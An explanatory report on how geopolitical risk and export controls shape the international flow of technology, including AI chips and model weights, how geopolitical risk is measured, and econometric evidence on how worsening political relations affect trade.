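# Geopolitical risk and the international flow of technology: export controls, the spread of AI capabilities and the governance of powerful technology

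## How technology crosses borders, and the claim that politics now decides where it goes

International technology transfer is the movement of technical knowledge, and of products that embody it, from one country to another. It happens when a factory imports a machine tool, or when an engineer trains abroad and returns home. Economists have usually explained where technology goes by saying that its owners send it where it earns the most profit. Governments also influence where it goes, above all through export controls, which are laws that forbid sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad without a government licence.

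Those controls have recently expanded. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it also began to control the computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. Firms also have to account for geopolitical risk, the chance that tension or conflict between states, including the restrictions they impose on each other, will disrupt exchange. A common claim is that this risk, rather than economic efficiency, now determines where technology goes. Whether that is true depends partly on what the claim means and partly on which route the technology takes.

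### Chips, models and licences

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once, and these operations make up most of the computation in running an AI model. Compute is the computing power these chips supply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the word to mean the chips and the software and infrastructure they need, and notes that it can also mean a number of calculations, usually per second.

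A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, rather than from hand-written instructions. During training, a computer processes a very large body of data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how developers release models, describes weights as the parameters that set how much a model attends to different parts of its input. Once training ends, the weights are a file. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to an estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but copying the file costs almost nothing. The developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish it as an open-weight model that anyone with the hardware can run.

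An export licence is a government's permission for a particular transfer. Most trade doesn't need one. Whether a transfer does depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on licences for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include shipping or transmitting an item out of the country, and also releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A conversation in an American laboratory can therefore need a licence. BIS treats such a release, called a "deemed export", as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

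### The routes, and what a government can stop on each

Hoekman, Maskus and Saggi (2004), in *Transfer of Technology to Developing Countries*, distinguish four channels through which technology crosses borders: trade in goods, the licensing of knowledge, foreign direct investment and the movement of people. Maskus (2004), in *Encouraging International Technology Transfer*, adds routes that involve no payment to the owner, such as taking a product apart to see how it works or reading a rival's patent applications. Downloads and remote use of computers, which fit the older rules badly, now matter too.

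Goods are the easiest form of technology to stop because they are physical objects that cross borders at known places and have to be declared. A buyer can use a machine without understanding the knowledge built into it, so refusing to ship the machine denies the buyer that use. But a government has much less control over sellers in countries that don't share its policy, buyers who resell the goods, or engineers who dismantle a unit that has already arrived.

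A technology licence is a private contract, distinct from an export licence, in which a firm buys the right to make or sell something, usually along with the know-how to do it. These deals are difficult even without politics, because a buyer cannot judge what a secret is worth before seeing it, and a seller who shows it has given it away. A written agreement between named companies leaves a record, and a government can forbid the contract or punish the parties, but it cannot take back what the seller has already taught the buyer's engineers.

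Foreign direct investment moves knowledge inside a single firm, from the parent company to a plant abroad. Some of it then reaches local suppliers, competitors who watch, and employees who leave. The host government can screen or refuse the investment, and the home government can restrict it or require export licences for the technology the plant needs. A host that tries to force the investor to share more technology may receive less. Hoekman and colleagues cite evidence that firms send newer technology to subsidiaries they own outright than to joint ventures or licensees. Spillovers to local firms are also not automatic. An early study of about 4,000 Venezuelan plants, reviewed in Keller (2021), *Knowledge Spillovers, Trade, and FDI*, found that a rise in the foreign share of an industry from zero to 10 percent was associated with a fall of almost 3 percent in the productivity of domestic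 plants, perhaps because foreign firms took their customers. Keller finds the later evidence, which uses better methods, more favourable to spillovers.

People who cross borders carry knowledge that isn't written down. Maskus suggests that study and training abroad may be an especially long-lasting form of transfer. Visas give a government control over who enters, and the deemed-export rule gives it some control over what visitors learn. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release to include spoken exchanges and visual inspections that reveal controlled technology. But agencies cannot monitor every conversation, and BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts permanent residents and "protected individuals", as well as fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish.

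Export law mostly stops controlling technology once it is published. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the US export rules do not apply to unclassified technology or software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, whether through a library, an open conference or a website, or to a manuscript that its author sends to a foreign journal editor for publication. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* also lists exemptions for teaching in catalogue courses and for published patents, unless a secrecy order covers the invention. A government could classify more research before it appears, but can do little to control it afterwards. Even so, a free paper is of little use to a reader without the training to apply it.

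Downloadable software falls under the same exclusion, except for certain encryption software and files that are ready to drive a machine tool in making a firearm, which stay controlled after publication. Regulators can therefore exclude dangerous files from the general freedom to publish. The United States partly did this for AI weights and then reversed course. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes how BIS removed a control on the export of advanced weights in November 2026, after earlier saying that it would not enforce the framework the control belonged to. Timing matters more than the law here, because a government can put pressure on a developer before release, but nobody can recall open weights once others have copied them. Governments can still restrict the chips that a downloaded model needs to run.

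In remote use, a customer sends a request over the internet to a computer in another country, which sends back an answer. The chip and the model's weights stay where they are. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the leading American models stay in the United States while their capabilities are sold around the world. In one respect this is easier to police than a shipment, because the supplier can cut off a customer at any time after the sale. But the supplier must first know who the customer is, and the sale may go through a reseller. A customer may also keep the answers and use them to train another model, which is known as distillation.

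It is less clear whether the law treats remote access as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) that, in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote access to software as an export if no technology or source code was transferred, but a June 2026 order to the AI company Anthropic did treat access to two of its models as an export. (The Commerce Department had lifted the order by the end of the month, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.) The November rule on rented computing power instead applies the licence requirement to the chips that go into the data centre, which a government can still withhold.

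### The efficiency benchmark

To say that politics has changed where technology goes, one needs an idea of where it would have gone otherwise. The usual benchmark is that an owner sends a technology wherever, and by whichever route, it expects the highest return. As a rough formula, the expected gain from a transfer is

$$R - T - L$$

where $R$ is the revenue from the foreign market, $T$ is the cost of making the technology work there, and $L$ is the expected loss to imitators.

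Earlier studies identify what affects each term. Hoekman and colleagues list market size, expected growth, proximity, workforce skills, the investment climate and the freedom to take licence income home. $T$ matters even within one company. Keller and Yeaple (2008), in *Global Production and Trade in the Knowledge Economy*, found that the cost of moving technology inside multinational firms helps to explain where they produce and what they trade. $L$ depends on patents, courts and the ease of copying. An owner who fears copying may choose a subsidiary over a licensee, send an older version of the technology, or stay out of the market.

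Good engineers help a country absorb a technology cheaply, which lowers $T$, but they can also copy it, which raises $L$. Consistent with this, Hoekman and colleagues report that stronger patent rights bring more trade to middle-income and large developing countries, where imitation is a real threat, but make no difference to trade with poor ones.

"Efficiency" in this benchmark means what is most profitable for the technology's owner, which is not always what is best for the world. Owners of new technology can charge well above cost, and they have no reason to count benefits to people who pay them nothing.

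The benchmark does not predict an even spread either. In 2001, according to Hoekman and colleagues, rich OECD countries earned about 97 percent of their royalties from other rich countries and made 72 percent of their net direct investment there. Low-income countries received 1.2 percent of the investment and accounted for almost none of the royalties. Differences in markets and skills could produce much of this gap without any hostility between states, so the uneven spread of technology is not by itself evidence that politics caused it.

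The benchmark already accounts for politics inside a country. Hoekman and colleagues count stable and transparent government among the things that attract licences and investment, and firms have long worried about political risks such as unrest or expropriation. Geopolitical risk adds another term, $G$, which is the expected loss from a ban, a refused licence or a sudden break between two governments. A firm that avoids a country because it expects a ban next year is still maximising profit. The contrast between geopolitical risk and efficiency is therefore about which costs determine the firm's decision, and about transfers that a government forbids even if they would be very profitable.

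### Three readings of the claim

The claim is often worded ambiguously. Hinrich Foundation's *How is geopolitical rivalry shaping global investment in critical technologies?* states that production and investment increasingly follow political alignment, trust and security "rather than only cost efficiency". Because of the word "only", the statement is true if politics now matters at all alongside cost, but a reader could easily take it to mean that politics matters more than cost.

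On the weak reading, firms still look mainly at $R$, $T$ and $L$, but a rise in geopolitical risk, $G$, changes their close decisions. Evidence for this would be a fall in technology trade, licensing or joint research between two countries after their relations worsen, compared with similar pairs whose relations held steady. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) uses a design of this kind to estimate how trade between two countries responds to changes in their geopolitical alignment, a score for how cooperative or hostile their relations are. The weak reading would lose support if well-measured flows did not change when relations worsened, or if an equal rise in trade through third countries offset a fall in direct trade, since the technology would still have arrived.

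The comparison with similar pairs is essential, as an episode from the study of trade and productivity shows. Coe and Helpman, in work of 1995 that Keller reviews, wanted to know whether imports carry foreign knowledge. For each country $c$ in year $t$ they added up the research stocks of its trading partners, weighting each partner $k$ by its share $m_{ck}$ of the country's imports:

$$S^f_{ct} = \sum_k m_{ck}\, S^d_{kt}$$

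Here $S^d_{kt}$ is partner $k$'s accumulated spending on research. Across 22 OECD countries, a higher $S^f$ went with higher productivity. Keller got much the same result after replacing the real import shares with random numbers, because productivity and research spending had both been rising for years and almost any weights would have linked them. The correlation was therefore weak evidence that import patterns affected productivity, though later work with data on separate industries did find that effect. Political tension and the rearrangement of supply chains may likewise rise together in a given decade for partly separate reasons, so a chart of both rising can't show how much one caused the other.

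The strong reading is that geopolitical risk now outweighs cost and productivity. For this to be true, differences in $G$ would have to explain more of where technology goes than differences in markets, costs, skills and legal protection combined. Many of America's allies are also rich and skilled and have dependable courts, so political and economic explanations both predict that technology will go there. Better tests are cases where the predictions differ, such as a large, skilled market in a rival state (China, for an American firm) or a friendly country where production is costly and engineers are scarce. If technology regularly goes to the friend and not to the more profitable rival, that supports the strong reading. The strong reading fails if market size and skills still account for most of the pattern, even if politics also has a clear effect. It could also hold for advanced chips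 and fail for medicines or farm machinery, so evidence from one tightly controlled industry can't show whether it holds for technology in general.

The policy reading is that geopolitical risk now drives what governments decide, whatever firms do. It is logically separate from the other two readings. A government may write its rules entirely with a rival in mind and see them fail because buyers find another route. Firms may also pull back out of fear before any rule exists, which is why *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* traces policy and non-policy channels separately. The policy reading can be tested by looking at whom the rules cover, which licences officials refuse and what sales they are prepared to give up. Rules that single out rivals, tighten as relations worsen and cost the country's own exporters money would support it. Rules that treat friendly countries and rivals alike,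 or that soften whenever a large domestic seller complains, would count against it. Official explanations are weaker evidence, since a government that wants to shelter an industry from competition can also cite national security.

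## What geopolitical risk is and how it is measured

Geopolitical risk is easily confused with political risk, geopolitical distance and trade policy uncertainty. Political risk arises inside one country and threatens anyone who does business there, whereas geopolitical risk depends on which two states are involved. Geopolitical distance is how far apart two states are politically. It isn't a risk in itself, though distant states may be more likely to restrict each other. Trade policy uncertainty is not knowing what tariffs, quotas or licence rules a government will set next, and a domestic election alone can raise it.

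The differences matter in some cases. In December 2024 South Korea's president briefly declared martial law. South Korea makes much of the world's memory chips, so American buyers faced more political risk, but the United States and South Korea remained allies and neither had a reason to stop the trade.

A rival country can be stable and still pose a risk, because its government may choose to cut off supply. The American Atlas V rocket, for example, used a Russian engine. *Foreign Political Risk and Technological Change* (Flynn, Levy and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Elon Musk argued at a 2014 Senate hearing that access to space therefore depended on President Putin's permission. That concern did not depend on how well the engine factory was run.

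The hardest case is geopolitical risk at a short geopolitical distance, where a country may be cut off by its ally. After the 2024 US election, according to Flynn and colleagues, the European Union made a major push to invest in military research so as to rely less on American weapons. The United States was still Europe's ally and American factories were running, but there was a danger that Washington might withhold supplies.

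Political risk can also turn into geopolitical risk. Flynn and colleagues examined trade restrictions since 2008 and found that a rise in political risk made a new restriction nearly 15 percentage points more likely between non-allies than between allies. A buyer whose supplier is in a rival country is therefore exposed both to turmoil there and to how governments react to it.

### Ratings of political risk

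The International Country Risk Guide (ICRG) is a long-running set of country ratings. PRS Group's *ICRG Methodology* describes a political risk index of 100 points, built from 12 weighted variables, and financial and economic risk indices of 50 points each. The combined score is half the sum of the three. A score of 80 or more means very low risk, and a score below 50 means very high risk.

Flynn and colleagues use only the 12 political variables, which they average into one figure for each country and year. Six of these describe government institutions, including corruption and the role of the military. The other six cover investment risk, socioeconomic conditions, ethnic and religious tension, and internal and external conflict. Only external conflict directly concerns other states, so a well-governed rival can be rated low-risk. But the ratings can also reflect international events, as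 when Russia's measured risk rose around its annexation of Crimea.

Each rating also describes a single country rather than its relationship with another. Russia has the same score for a buyer in Belarus as for one in Poland, although the two buyers face very different chances of losing their supplies. Outsiders can't easily check the ratings because the PRS Group shares the paper explaining its approach only with clients.

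### Counting newspaper articles

In *Measuring Geopolitical Risk*, Caldara and Iacoviello (2022) track how often newspapers write about wars, terrorism and tension between states. Their program searches ten newspapers from the United States, Britain and Canada for pairs of words that suggest such events. An article counts if, for example, "war" appears within two words of "fear", unless it also contains a word such as "movie" or "anniversary". The index is the share of each month's articles that count, scaled to average 100 over 1985 to 2019. A version using three American newspapers goes back to 1900. Caldara and Iacoviello concede that "risk" is a slight misnomer, because the index rises when a war breaks out as well as when one threatens. They also publish separate series for threats and acts.

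The choice of search terms strongly affects which technology news the index counts. "Sanction" and "embargo" count only if the article also contains a military word such as "troops" or "weapon", so a report on a new licence rule for chips may not register. A report on "trade war fears" can, because the list of excluded phrases includes "price war" but not "trade war". Between 2017 and 2020, the peaks that Caldara and Iacoviello label are crises with North Korea and Iran, not the trade war between the United States and China, which began in 2018.

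The index does better at separating geopolitical risk from uncertainty about policy. Caldara and Iacoviello compared it with an older newspaper-based index of economic policy uncertainty, which covers more than trade policy. The geopolitical index did not move around presidential elections, when policy uncertainty is high. It was high when Russia annexed Crimea, but the policy index did not rise then.

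However, counting words produces many errors. *The AI-GPR Index* (Iacoviello and Tong, 2026) cites an audit of the original index in which 21 percent of the articles counted were not about geopolitical risk, while 2.6 percent of the articles left out were. Because the articles left out make up about 97 percent of the total, these rates imply that the search missed about as many relevant articles as it found.

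In the new index, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the opening of each article and scores it from 0 to 1. The model can also identify which country started a confrontation and which responded. Iacoviello and Tong point out that a word count cannot show who is threatening whom. The new method is less transparent than a list of search terms, which anyone can inspect, because nobody can fully trace how a language model arrives at a score.

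Both indices depend on what editors print. BBVA Research's *Geopolitical risk and economic policy uncertainty* (2025) explains that such measures assume more coverage means more uncertainty. Caldara and Iacoviello admit that their index may miss changes that unfold over years, such as the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. Their separate series for 44 countries are based on American newspapers, so the series for France reflects an American view of France.

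Other researchers have tried to correct for this. Alonso-Alvarez, Bukina and colleagues (2026), in *Geopolitical risk*, measure how each country perceives threats from particular regions, including Russia and China. Ioannou, Prioriello and Durrani, in *Measuring geoeconomic tension*, applied language models to almost 20 million articles from newspapers in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The models separated geopolitical tension in the narrow sense from "geoeconomic" tension, in which governments use economic policy for geopolitical ends. One of the resulting series covers only technology, so it is closer to the subject of export controls than an index dominated by wars.

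### Votes at the United Nations

Geopolitical distance usually comes from votes in the UN General Assembly. The simplest version is the share of votes on which two countries agree, but that share can change just because the agenda did. A war may bring a series of resolutions one year and none the next. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten introduced a more careful method in 2017, which economists have since adopted widely, according to *Measuring Geopolitical Fragmentation*. A statistical model places every country on a line so that countries close together tend to vote alike, and it adjusts for changes in the agenda. If $\theta_{it}$ is the position of country $i$ in year $t$, its distance from country $j$ is

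$$d_{ij,t} = |\theta_{it} - \theta_{jt}|$$

The countries' positions show which one moved, which the distance alone does not. *The world isn't moving away from the U.S*, written for Good Authority by the scholar who maintains the data, uses the positions to argue that most countries changed their voting very little while the United States changed a lot. A growing distance between the United States and an ally may therefore be due entirely to changes in US voting.

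A country's score can also jump within two years. In data from the Federal Reserve's *Fragmentation?* (2025), Austria's score rose from −0.31 in 2021 to 0.14 in 2023 and Argentina's rose from −0.89 to −0.46, while Afghanistan's hardly changed. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine between those dates. The jumps may reflect a real change of outlook, or partly a change in what the Assembly was voting on that the model did not fully adjust for.

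A more serious problem is that countries can vote alike and still be enemies, as India and Pakistan do, and Greece and Türkiye. In *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization*, Fan, Wo and Xiang compared the UN distances with their own record of how pairs of states behaved towards each other. After the 1960s the correlation between the two averaged only 0.06. UN votes mostly show where a country stands on global issues. The voting distance between the United States and China responded only weakly when their relations worsened after 2018.

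### Scoring events between two states

To build their alignment score, Fan, Wo and Xiang had a language model with web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, look for the major political events between every pair of 193 countries in each year from 1950 to 2024. It found 833,485. The model also sorted the events by type and scored each from −10 for the most hostile to +10 for the most cooperative, using a standard scale from political science as its guide. For the United States and China in 2024 it recorded seven:

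| Event in 2024 | Score | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Defence chiefs meet in Singapore | +4.5 | Non-economic |
| Talks on military incidents at sea resume | +4.0 | Non-economic |
| US Secretary of State Antony Blinken visits China | +3.0 | Non-economic |
| US raises tariffs on Chinese goods | −6.5 | Tariff |
| US sanctions Chinese firms that supply Russia's arms industry | −7.0 | Sanction |
| US adds 42 Chinese companies to the Entity List | −7.0 | Sanction |
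| China holds military exercises around Taiwan | −8.0 | Non-economic |

(The Entity List names foreign organisations to which listed American exports need a licence.) These scores average about −2.4, and dividing by 10 gives an annual score of −0.24.

One year's events say little about a long relationship, so the final score also carries the past forward:

$$S_t = (1-\phi_t)\,S_{t-1} + \phi_t\,\tilde S_t, \qquad \phi_t = \frac{n_t}{N_t}, \qquad N_t = 0.7\,N_{t-1} + n_t$$

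Here $\tilde S_t$ is the annual score, $n_t$ is the number of events this year, and $N_t$ is a running count in which past events lose 30 percent of their weight each year. If a pair has seven events every year, $N_t$ settles at about 23 and $\phi_t$ at 0.3. This year's events then make up 30 percent of the new score, and last year's score makes up the rest. A pair with a score of −0.10 that had a year like the one in the table would move to −0.14. The score always lies between −1 and +1. It fades towards zero in years without recorded events, so two countries that don't interact come to look neutral.

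Unlike a country rating, this score describes a pair of states, and unlike the UN distance, it responds to what they do to each other. But averaging can hide one ally cutting off another. Suppose two allies have ten friendly events in a year, each scored +4, and one of them then imposes an export ban scored −7. The annual score falls only from 0.40 to 0.30. The score is also the same in both directions, so it doesn't show who restricted whom.

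When Fan, Wo and Xiang repeated the scoring with other language models, the results had a correlation of 0.88 with the originals. Rerunning the same model gave a correlation of 0.93. This suggests the scoring is consistent, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy, because models trained on much the same public record may miss the same events.

### From a country's risk to an industry's exposure

A risky country matters little to an industry that buys nothing there. Flynn and colleagues therefore combine the ICRG ratings with import data. The exposure of industry $i$ in year $t$ is a sum over all supplier countries $c$:

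$$\text{Exposure}_{it} = \sum_c \text{Risk}_{ct} \times (\text{ImportShare}_{ict})^2$$

An industry that buys 80 percent of its imports from a country with a risk of 0.5 and 20 percent from one with a risk of 0.1 has an exposure of $0.5 \times 0.8^2 + 0.1 \times 0.2^2 = 0.324$. If it changes those shares to 40 and 60 percent, its exposure falls to $0.5 \times 0.4^2 + 0.1 \times 0.6^2 = 0.116$.

Squaring each country's share of purchases gives much more weight to dependence on one supplier. In the example, exposure falls by 64 percent with squaring, compared with 38 percent (from 0.42 to 0.26) without it. Squaring also lowers the measured exposure of an industry that spreads its purchases among equally risky countries. Buying everything from one country with a risk of 0.5 gives an exposure of 0.5, while splitting purchases equally between two such countries gives 0.25. The lower figure makes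 sense if supplies from the two countries are unlikely to fail together, but much less sense if a single war could stop both.

The measure also gives odd results at the extremes. An industry that relies entirely on one safe supplier with a risk of 0.1 scores 0.10, slightly more than the 0.09 for an industry that buys equally from ten dangerous suppliers, each with a risk of 0.9. Flynn and colleagues therefore also control for import concentration separately, and they report similar results when they don't square the shares.

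For most of their work they fix the shares at their average before 2000. If the shares could change over time, a firm that stopped using a risky supplier out of fear would lower its measured exposure, as in the example, and its response to risk would be mistaken for an absence of risk. However, old shares may describe today's supply chains badly.

On its own, the formula measures exposure to political risk. To account for relations between states, Flynn and colleagues add up the risk from allies and non-allies separately, using alliance records or UN votes to identify allies. Their main alliance data end in 2012, and a state that cuts off its partners still counts as their ally while the treaty lasts.

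### When a measure contains what it is meant to explain

Researchers use these measures to explain changes in trade and technology, but some of the measures already include those changes. Adding a company to the Entity List is an export control, and it lowers the alignment score directly. If exports of controlled goods then fall as alignment falls, part of the finding is merely that export controls reduce exports. Without the three economic events in the table, the 2024 score for the United States and China would be +0.09 instead of −0.24, because the diplomatic meetings would outweigh the exercises around Taiwan.

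Causation may also run the other way, if lost trade harms relations or a rival's success in an industry provokes hostility. This is less of a problem for Flynn and colleagues, since research in one American industry is unlikely to cause unrest abroad. They link greater exposure to foreign risk to more patenting, and they found no sign that patenting rose before the risk did. The link disappeared when they weighted foreign risk by American exports instead of imports, which suggests that worry about supplies explains it.

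Fan, Wo and Xiang deliberately include trade restrictions in their score because they want to estimate the full effect of worsening relations, including the sanctions that come with it. This is reasonable for estimating how much politics disrupts trade, but it makes the score unsuitable for testing whether tension leads governments to impose controls, because the controls would count as both cause and effect.

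Answering the second question requires a score that leaves out export controls. Fan, Wo and Xiang built separate scores from economic and non-economic events. The non-economic score had about as large an effect on trade as the full score and predicted sanctions in much the same way. This is their best answer, but the two kinds of event are hard to separate. Blinken's visit counts as non-economic even though trade frictions were on the agenda, and a government may cancel a summit because of a chip ban.

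They also checked whether trade changed before relations did, and found no such pattern four to eight years ahead. But their method sets the estimates for the last three years before the change to zero, and firms would be most likely to anticipate trouble in those years. Another check uses 26 unexpected deaths of leaders in office and 56 close elections, whose timing probably had little to do with trade. Trade responded to the changes in alignment around these events much as it did in general, with wider margins of error. However, a new leader may change trade policy as well as foreign policy.

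Fan, Wo and Xiang tested whether trade affects relations by using changes in the cost of sea and air transport, which increase trade between some pairs of countries more than others for largely non-political reasons. The resulting growth in trade had no detectable effect on later alignment. This is good evidence about trade as a whole but weaker evidence about advanced chips, because a government may worry about what a rival could do with even a few shipments.

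## How much politics changes trade, licensing and joint research

Economists usually study trade between pairs of countries with a gravity equation, named for its resemblance to Newton's law of gravity. In the simplest version, trade rises with the size of the two economies and falls with the distance between them. Researchers then add other features of the pair, such as a common language, a shared border or the state of political relations.

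The gravity equation roughly approximates the efficiency benchmark. The size of the importing economy is a proxy for the revenue a seller can expect, while distance and language capture some of the cost of doing business there. If the weak reading of the claim about politics is right, trade between two countries should fall when their relations worsen. If the strong reading is right, relations should also explain more of the pattern of trade than size, distance and language do.

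### Trade after relations change

In *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization*, Fan, Wo and Xiang concentrate on 32 economies that have ranked among the world's 20 largest at some point since 1960. Trade among these countries makes up between 59 and 71 percent of the world total, depending on the year. They estimate how exports from country $o$ to country $d$ respond $h$ years after a change in alignment:

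$$\ln X_{od,t+h} = \beta_h S_{od,t} + \text{recent trade and alignment} + \delta_{od} + \delta_{ot} + \delta_{dt} + \varepsilon_{od,t+h}$$

Here $X$ is the value of exports, $S$ is the alignment score, $\beta_h$ is the effect after $h$ years and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. The $\delta$ terms control for other influences on trade. $\delta_{od}$ absorbs anything permanent about the pair, such as distance. $\delta_{ot}$ absorbs anything that affected all of the exporter's sales in a given year, such as a banking crisis, and $\delta_{dt}$ does the same for the importer's purchases. The estimate therefore depends on whether, for example, trade between China and Japan fell more than their trade with other countries after the two quarrelled.

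Trade began to respond within a year, and the response peaked after about six years. It then faded because relations tend to recover. About half of a typical change in alignment disappears within three years. Fan, Wo and Xiang also calculated that a permanent rise of one unit in the score would raise the logarithm of trade by about 0.78 after 20 years. Real changes are much smaller. One standard deviation is 0.26, roughly the amount by which the score for the United States and China fell around the 2018 trade war. A lasting improvement of that size would raise trade by $e^{0.26 \times 0.78} - 1$, or about 22 percent.

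Improving relations between countries may raise trade more than worsening relations reduce it. When Fan, Wo and Xiang scored cooperative and hostile events separately, trade responded more strongly to the cooperative ones, perhaps because existing contracts and factories keep some trade going after relations worsen. Within NATO and the European Union, changes in alignment had no statistically clear effect on trade.

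Gopinath, Gourinchas and colleagues (2024) also found an effect, using a quite different method. In *Changing Global Linkages*, they used UN votes to sort countries into a bloc leaning towards the United States, a bloc leaning towards China and a nonaligned group. UN votes are a poor guide to relations between two particular countries, but this method only needs them to identify broad camps. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, trade between the blocs fell by about 11 percent and the number of announced foreign investment projects between them fell by about 12 percent, relative to trade and investment within the blocs.

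The investment figure is less certain than the trade figure. It was 20 percent in Gopinath's April 2024 version of the paper, and the later estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. The trade figure is also partly due to one unusual case, the collapse of Russia's trade with the euro area after the invasion. But the trade results broadly hold when Gopinath and colleagues leave out the United States or China, so they don't just reflect the rivalry between those two countries.

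Both studies support the weak reading, but they offer less evidence on how worse relations reduce trade. Fan, Wo and Xiang estimate that sanctions account for roughly 18 percent of the response of trade, and tariffs for at most 2.7 percent. A permanent one-unit deterioration in relations raises the probability of trade sanctions by about 12 percentage points, and such sanctions lower the logarithm of trade by about 0.4, so trade sanctions contribute 0.05 to the decline. Financial and travel sanctions bring the contribution to 0.14, out of a total effect of 0.78.

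Nervous firms may not account for all of the remaining four-fifths, because the calculation leaves out government restrictions other than tariffs and sanctions. These restrictions also become more common as relations worsen, and Fan, Wo and Xiang did not estimate how much trade they prevent. Public opinion may also play a part. People surveyed in countries with better relations viewed each other more favourably, and trade was higher where they did.

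The finding that tariffs play a small role may also be out of date. The tariff data begin in 1995, and for most of the period since, world trade rules have required governments to charge most of their partners the same rate. According to the World Trade Organization (WTO), the share of world trade on those equal terms fell in 2025, from 80 percent the year before. Governments that stop charging equal rates can more easily aim tariffs at rivals.

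### Trade through third countries

A fall in direct trade matters less if the same goods arrive by another route. Between 2017 and 2023, China's share of American goods imports dropped from 22 to 14 percent. Gopinath and colleagues found that the countries that gained most in the American market, such as Vietnam and Mexico, also tended to receive a larger share of China's exports and new investment projects. This pattern was strongest for products that the United States had placed tariffs on in 2018, and it did not exist before the tensions began. It is a correlation, but steady growth in low-cost countries would not easily explain it.

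These "connector" countries are new. During the Cold War, trade with nonaligned countries fell by about 37 percent relative to trade within the blocs, and Gopinath and colleagues found no sign that those countries passed goods from one side to the other. Since 2022, trade with nonaligned countries has broadly kept up with trade within the blocs, though it weakened slightly in the latest quarters they examined.

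Trade between the United States and China fell by about a quarter, or $170 billion, in 2025, while Cambodia, Egypt, Indonesia and Viet Nam acted as intermediaries, according to UNCTAD's *Global Trade Update (April 2026)*. The WTO reports that China also sent more of its exports to Asia, Africa and Latin America. World trade grew faster than forecasters expected, which Freight News' *World trade outlook slows amid Middle East conflict* attributes to surging sales of products for AI. However, the United States raised tariffs on its allies as well as on China that year, so the drop in trade with China can't be attributed to geopolitical risk alone.

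Fan, Wo and Xiang put their estimates into a model of trade among 78 countries to find out how much of the lost trade reappears elsewhere. If wages and prices could not change, worsening relations since 1995 would have reduced world trade in 2021 by 8.3 percent. When wages and prices adjust and buyers turn to other suppliers, the loss is 5.3 percent. In the model, rerouting and other adjustments recover only a little over a third of the lost trade, which is consistent with the weak reading.

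Tariff cuts over the same period added about 7.5 percent to world trade, so worse political relations cancelled roughly 70 percent of that gain, but this share is uncertain. Given statistical error alone, the political loss could be between 3.4 and 7.4 percent, and an earlier version of *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization*, from September 2025, put it at 7 percentage points. The estimated gain from tariff cuts also depends heavily on how readily buyers switch between countries' goods. Under other plausible assumptions, the gain is as low as 4.7 percent, in which case worse relations cancelled more than all of it, or as high as 12.3 percent, in which case they cancelled 43 percent.

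Pairs of countries that include the United States, Russia or China account for about 55 percent of the loss, and disputes among other countries account for the rest.

Most of the evidence on rerouting concerns Chinese goods bound for American buyers. A Vietnamese factory that assembles furniture from Chinese parts helps its customers avoid a tariff, but that is little evidence of whether an American chip that Washington refuses to license can reach China. Rerouting may also leave some technology in the countries that goods pass through. Gopinath and colleagues found that the link between these countries' imports from China and their exports to the United States was weaker when products were defined more narrowly, as one would expect if workers there turn Chinese parts into different products. In a second article also called *Changing Global Linkages*, Gopinath, Gourinchas and colleagues (2025)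 found that production moves to countries whose exports face few restrictions. Some of the know-how needed to run a factory usually moves with it.

### Politics against distance, size and cost

To compare politics with the other influences on trade, Fan, Wo and Xiang tested how much worse a gravity equation fits the data for their 32 major economies when they remove one variable at a time:

| Variable removed | Loss of fit, 1962–2024 (%) | Before 1990 (%) | After 1990 (%) |
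|---|---|---|---|
| Physical distance | 49.7 | 44.8 | 50.6 |
| Linguistic distance | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Geopolitical alignment | 2.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 |
| Shared border | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Alignment matters about as much as linguistic distance and far less than physical distance. After 1990, its estimated effect in this comparison is too small to distinguish from zero. The equation's total $R^2$ is only 0.179, so the percentages appear to be shares of the variation it explains, not of all variation in trade.

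If anything, this comparison overstates the relative importance of politics. The equation includes a separate term for each exporter and each importer in every year, and these terms absorb the size of each economy, its general level of skills and its overall costs. The comparison is therefore only between political alignment and other features of each pair of countries, and the share that politics explains would look even smaller if market size were included.

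A 22 percent effect on trade is compatible with such a small share because the distances between countries vary enormously. In the same equation, a pair twice as far apart as another trades about 43 percent less. A pair ten times as far apart, as Paris and Tokyo are compared with Paris and Berlin, trades about 85 percent less. No ordinary quarrel has an effect that large, and a difference of one standard deviation in alignment goes with a difference in trade of only about 13 percent. The 22 percent figure is larger because it comes from following the same pair over many years, as buyers and sellers adjust.

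The shares are averages over many pairs of countries and many years, so they can hide a complete break between two of them. They also reflect a long period of fairly good relations among large economies. Fan, Wo and Xiang estimated the effect of alignment separately for each year and found that it was large during the Cold War, small afterwards and larger again from 2018.

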